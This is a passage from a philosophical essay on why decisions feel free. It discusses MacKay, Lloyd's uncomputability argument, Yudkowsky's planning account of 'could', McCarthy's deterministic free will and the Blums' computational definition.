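Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, objects to MacKay along these lines. He suspects that a powerful enough method could find a prediction that includes its own effect on the reader, though he calls this a fallible intuition. Such a prediction exists for every diner except the contrary one.

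MacKay replied that an adjusted prediction is true only if the diner believes it. She would be right to believe it, but she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. Nothing therefore obliges her to accept it. C. Tinker defends this reply in an article for the journal *Churchman*. It may hold for the suggestible diner, but the one who loves porridge will choose it whether or not she believes the prediction, so she would be wrong to disbelieve it. Reading the prediction changed her brain without changing her choice. By MacKay's test, that choice would then belong with sneezes, even though nothing stops her from taking the prunes.

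The philosopher William Hasker objected that a prediction a decider was bound to accept would threaten her freedom even if nobody showed it to her. This challenges MacKay's claim that she *is* free, but it matters less for why she feels free, since a prediction she never hears about can't affect how the choice feels to her.

### A program that does the opposite

The contrary diner has a counterpart in computer science. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Lloyd applies this result to decisions. He treats a decider as a program that, given a question, answers yes, answers no or runs forever. He argues that no general method can correctly predict what every such decider will do.

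Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, give a compact proof for deciders that answer yes or no. With Lloyd's undecided deciders added, it goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a program called Predict. Given a description of any decider and any question, it always correctly outputs "yes", "no" or "never decides".
2. Use Predict to build a decider called Contrary. Given the description of some decider, Contrary runs Predict to find out how that decider would respond to its own description.
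3. If the prediction is "yes", Contrary answers no. If the prediction is "no" or "never decides", Contrary answers yes.
4. Now give Contrary its own description. Whatever Predict outputs about Contrary, Contrary does something else.

Predict is therefore wrong about Contrary, which contradicts our assumption that it is never wrong, so no such program can exist. The argument does not involve chance. Nayakar and Srikanth also argue that free will requires something beyond physics, but the proof does not support this, since Contrary uses only ordinary computing steps.

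The theorem has limited implications for people, because a method could correctly predict everyone who has ever lived and fail only on strange programs like Contrary. Lloyd accepts that many decisions are predictable. He claims only that some are not, and that no method can always identify those beforehand. The theorem also assumes that deciders have unlimited time and memory, whereas people have limited amounts of both.

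### No shortcut that always works

Lloyd therefore proves another theorem, about deciders with a deadline. Each decider has a maximum number of steps, and failing to answer within that limit counts as a no. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment will have to fight.

If a decider has a deadline, one can always predict its decision by running a copy of it until time is up. But any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting. If a method always finished within the decider's time limit, someone could build a decider that uses the method to predict itself and then does the opposite before its deadline, making the prediction wrong. Lloyd adapts this proof from the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who also showed that about the square of the time limit is enough, which is on the order of a million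 steps for a limit of 1,000.

A small deterministic procedure shows what it is like to have no obvious shortcut. To choose between soup and salad, start with a whole number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add 1. Keep going until you reach 1, and count the steps. Have soup if the count is even and salad if it is odd. Starting from 7, the numbers are

7 → 22 → 11 → 34 → 17 → 52 → 26 → 13 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

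which is 16 steps, so you have soup. Starting from 9 takes 19 steps, so you have salad.

Anyone who knows the rule and the starting number knows everything that determines the outcome, but most people would have to go through the steps to find it. Some starting numbers are easier. For example, 1,024 is ten 2s multiplied together, so it takes ten halvings to reach 1, and you can see immediately that you will have soup. Lloyd's theorem allows shortcuts like this because it rules out only a shortcut that works for every decider and every question.

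Lloyd sometimes makes the stronger claim that people cannot know what they will decide without going through a process at least as involved as deciding. His own lunches are a counterexample. His wife could predict his order by remembering what he ordered last time, without imagining him working through the menu, and he could have done the same.

### Predictable choices and unpredictable hiccups

Lloyd ends with a test in which people ask themselves four questions: whether they make decisions, whether they do so by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate, whether they can model their own and others' behaviour, and whether they can predict their own decisions. He thinks someone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe she has free will. He says a person who answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat fails the test, but he thinks a computer's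 operating system could pass.

But people can predict many of their decisions. The weights people stated in Cash and Oppenheimer's study predicted most of their later choices, and almost anyone can say in advance that they will turn down a rotten apple. If choices felt free because people could not foresee them, such easy choices should feel the least free, but Lau and colleagues found the opposite. People did judge decisions with conflicting information to be more open, so not knowing what they will choose may help explain why a choice seems open to them, but it doesn't explain the ratings of freedom.

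Fink thinks that deliberation requires not knowing the result, because someone who already knows it has made her decision. He also distinguishes knowing something from having it in mind, which could explain Lloyd's lunches. Lloyd could presumably have told anyone who asked what he usually ordered, but perhaps he wasn't thinking of it while he read the menu.

Other cases are harder to explain this way. Melamed's man who keeps checking his front door presumably expects to check it again, yet he says he could leave it alone. This is only one example, but it suggests people can feel able to do something they are fairly sure they won't do.

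Being unable to predict an event is also not enough to make it feel free. When a forecast is wrong, nobody concludes that the rain was free to fall. The same is true of events in one's own body, such as hiccups. A person can't tell when the next one will come, but she doesn't feel that she is choosing it.

### Options within reach

When people choose, unlike when they hiccup, they think of several outcomes as things they could bring about. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains this with the simple planning programs of early artificial intelligence. Such a program has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. It works forward from the start and labels a state "reachable" if some series of actions would lead to it. Likewise, someone in San Jose who knows how to drive to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, knows she can get to Berkeley, even if she never goes.

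Yudkowsky thinks that people's brains plan in a similar way, and that this label feels from the inside like "I could do that". To choose an action, a planner has to suppose that it takes each of several actions and work out what would follow. It will take only one of them, but it can't tell which until it has finished comparing them, because the comparison is how it chooses.

The computer scientist John McCarthy gives a bare version of such a procedure. In the simplest case in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005), there are two actions, *a* and *b*:

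choice = *a*, if the person prefers the result of *a* to the result of *b*

choice = *b*, otherwise

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who will have $2 million if he takes one action and $1 million if he takes the other. This list of results determines which action he will take only when combined with his preference for more money. A deterministic process can therefore contain a list of alternatives, and McCarthy thinks the sensation of free will arises because people can introspect the stage at which they have this list. He would not credit free will to a program that plays tic-tac-toe by looking up each position in a table, even though it could make the same moves as a program that compares possible moves, because it never considers an alternative. The soup-or-salad procedure is hard to foresee, but it never compares soup with salad either.

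On this account, people can truly say that they could do something they are certain not to do. Yudkowsky's example is someone who has no wish to die but says she could jump off a cliff. She means that she would jump if she chose to, which may be true even if it is physically impossible that she will choose to. In "I could have a heart attack at any time," "could" means only that a heart attack has some probability, since nobody can have one at will. Rain and hiccups are also possible in this weaker sense.

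Yudkowsky also suggests that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action except one is impossible, as if their planning had already ruled the others out. This might explain why so many participants in the study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues thought that events in a deterministic world would have to happen no matter what.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that possibilities of this kind are only ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about orbits might think that Mars could be anywhere. After learning how orbits work, he could still say that Mars could be anywhere "if it wanted to", but this would tell him nothing. The comparison seems unfair to me, because Mars has no wants and its path does not depend on comparing places it might go. What a diner eats does depend on which dish she ends up preferring, so it is true, and useful for her to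 know, that she can have the fish if she wants it.

### The Blums' definition

In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2022), the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum turn this idea into a definition. They define the *feeling* of free will as a person's conscious knowledge that she can compute the consequences of different courses of action and then choose whichever best suits her goals. She need only be able to compute as much as her time, memory, computing power and information allow. They define free will itself as the ability to make a decision that violates the laws of physics, an ability nobody has.

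The Blums illustrate the definition with an imaginary machine that contains millions of specialised processors. The processors compete to put short messages on a small "stage", and each winning message goes out to all of them. They count whatever is on the stage as conscious. When the machine has to choose a chess move, that question reaches the stage, followed by suggestions and some of their consequences. Throughout, the machine has a record that several moves are available and that it will make whichever one it judges best. The argument does not depend on chance. The machine could get its random numbers from a fixed formula and be completely deterministic.

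Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, reject Lloyd's explanation. They agree that people do not consciously know a decision until they have made it, but say that people feel free because they recognise that they have choices and must keep deliberating to select one.

This account deals with hiccups better than Lloyd's does, but the Blums support it with reasoning about a machine rather than experiments on people. They accept that their definitions do not prove that the machine is conscious in the ordinary sense.

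Some of the evidence from magic fits the Blums' view. People who knew that they would get Paris whichever destinations they touched felt less free than people who did not know, as one would expect if feeling free depends on thinking that one's choice can lead to different results. But when people pushed a playing card forward, feeling free was almost unrelated to feeling that they had deliberated. This result fits poorly with the Blums' shorter paper, which identifies the feeling of freedom with the conscious thinking that a person does while choosing. Their other definition fits it better, since someone can know that she is able to compare the cards without comparing them.

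### Not knowing the result and not knowing the causes

Spinoza attributes the feeling of freedom to ignorance of causes. If the feeling comes instead from not knowing the result, learning every cause would not be enough to remove it. The starting number and the rule fully explain why you end up with soup, but you can know both without knowing that you will. Melamed thinks that seeing every cause of one's wants would remove the feeling. On the accounts in this section, that could happen only after a person had followed the causes through to their outcome, which for a hard decision might take as long as deciding.

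An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose some diners learn that people tend to order whatever is at the top of the menu, so they know one possible cause of their choice but not what they will order. Others receive only a usually reliable forecast that they will order the fish, which gives them information about the result but not its causes. If Spinoza is right, the diners who learned about the menu should feel less free. If the feeling depends on not knowing the result, the forecast should make the choice feel less open, at least to diners who believe it. MacKay would expect many of them to treat the forecast as an invitation to make up their minds again. The button experiment by Deery and colleagues did not test this kind of uncertainty.

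People could also know all their reasons for a decision and still not see that those reasons together settle it. In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines someone who runs into a burning orphanage to save a child. Looking back, she considers each of her motives and finds that none would have compelled her by itself, so she concludes that she must have added something extra, her free will. Suppose she has three motives worth 2 points each and acts if the total reaches 5. One or two motives are not enough, but all three make 6. If she considered them one at a time, she could know the exact weight of each and still conclude that something extra was needed.

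The Blums give Spinoza's kind of ignorance some role in the feeling of free will. Most of the activity of their machine's processors never reaches the stage, so a decision can seem to come from nowhere. In their longer paper, they list this ignorance among the things that produce the feeling, along with knowing that there are choices. In the shorter one, they still describe the hidden processing but leave ignorance off the list.
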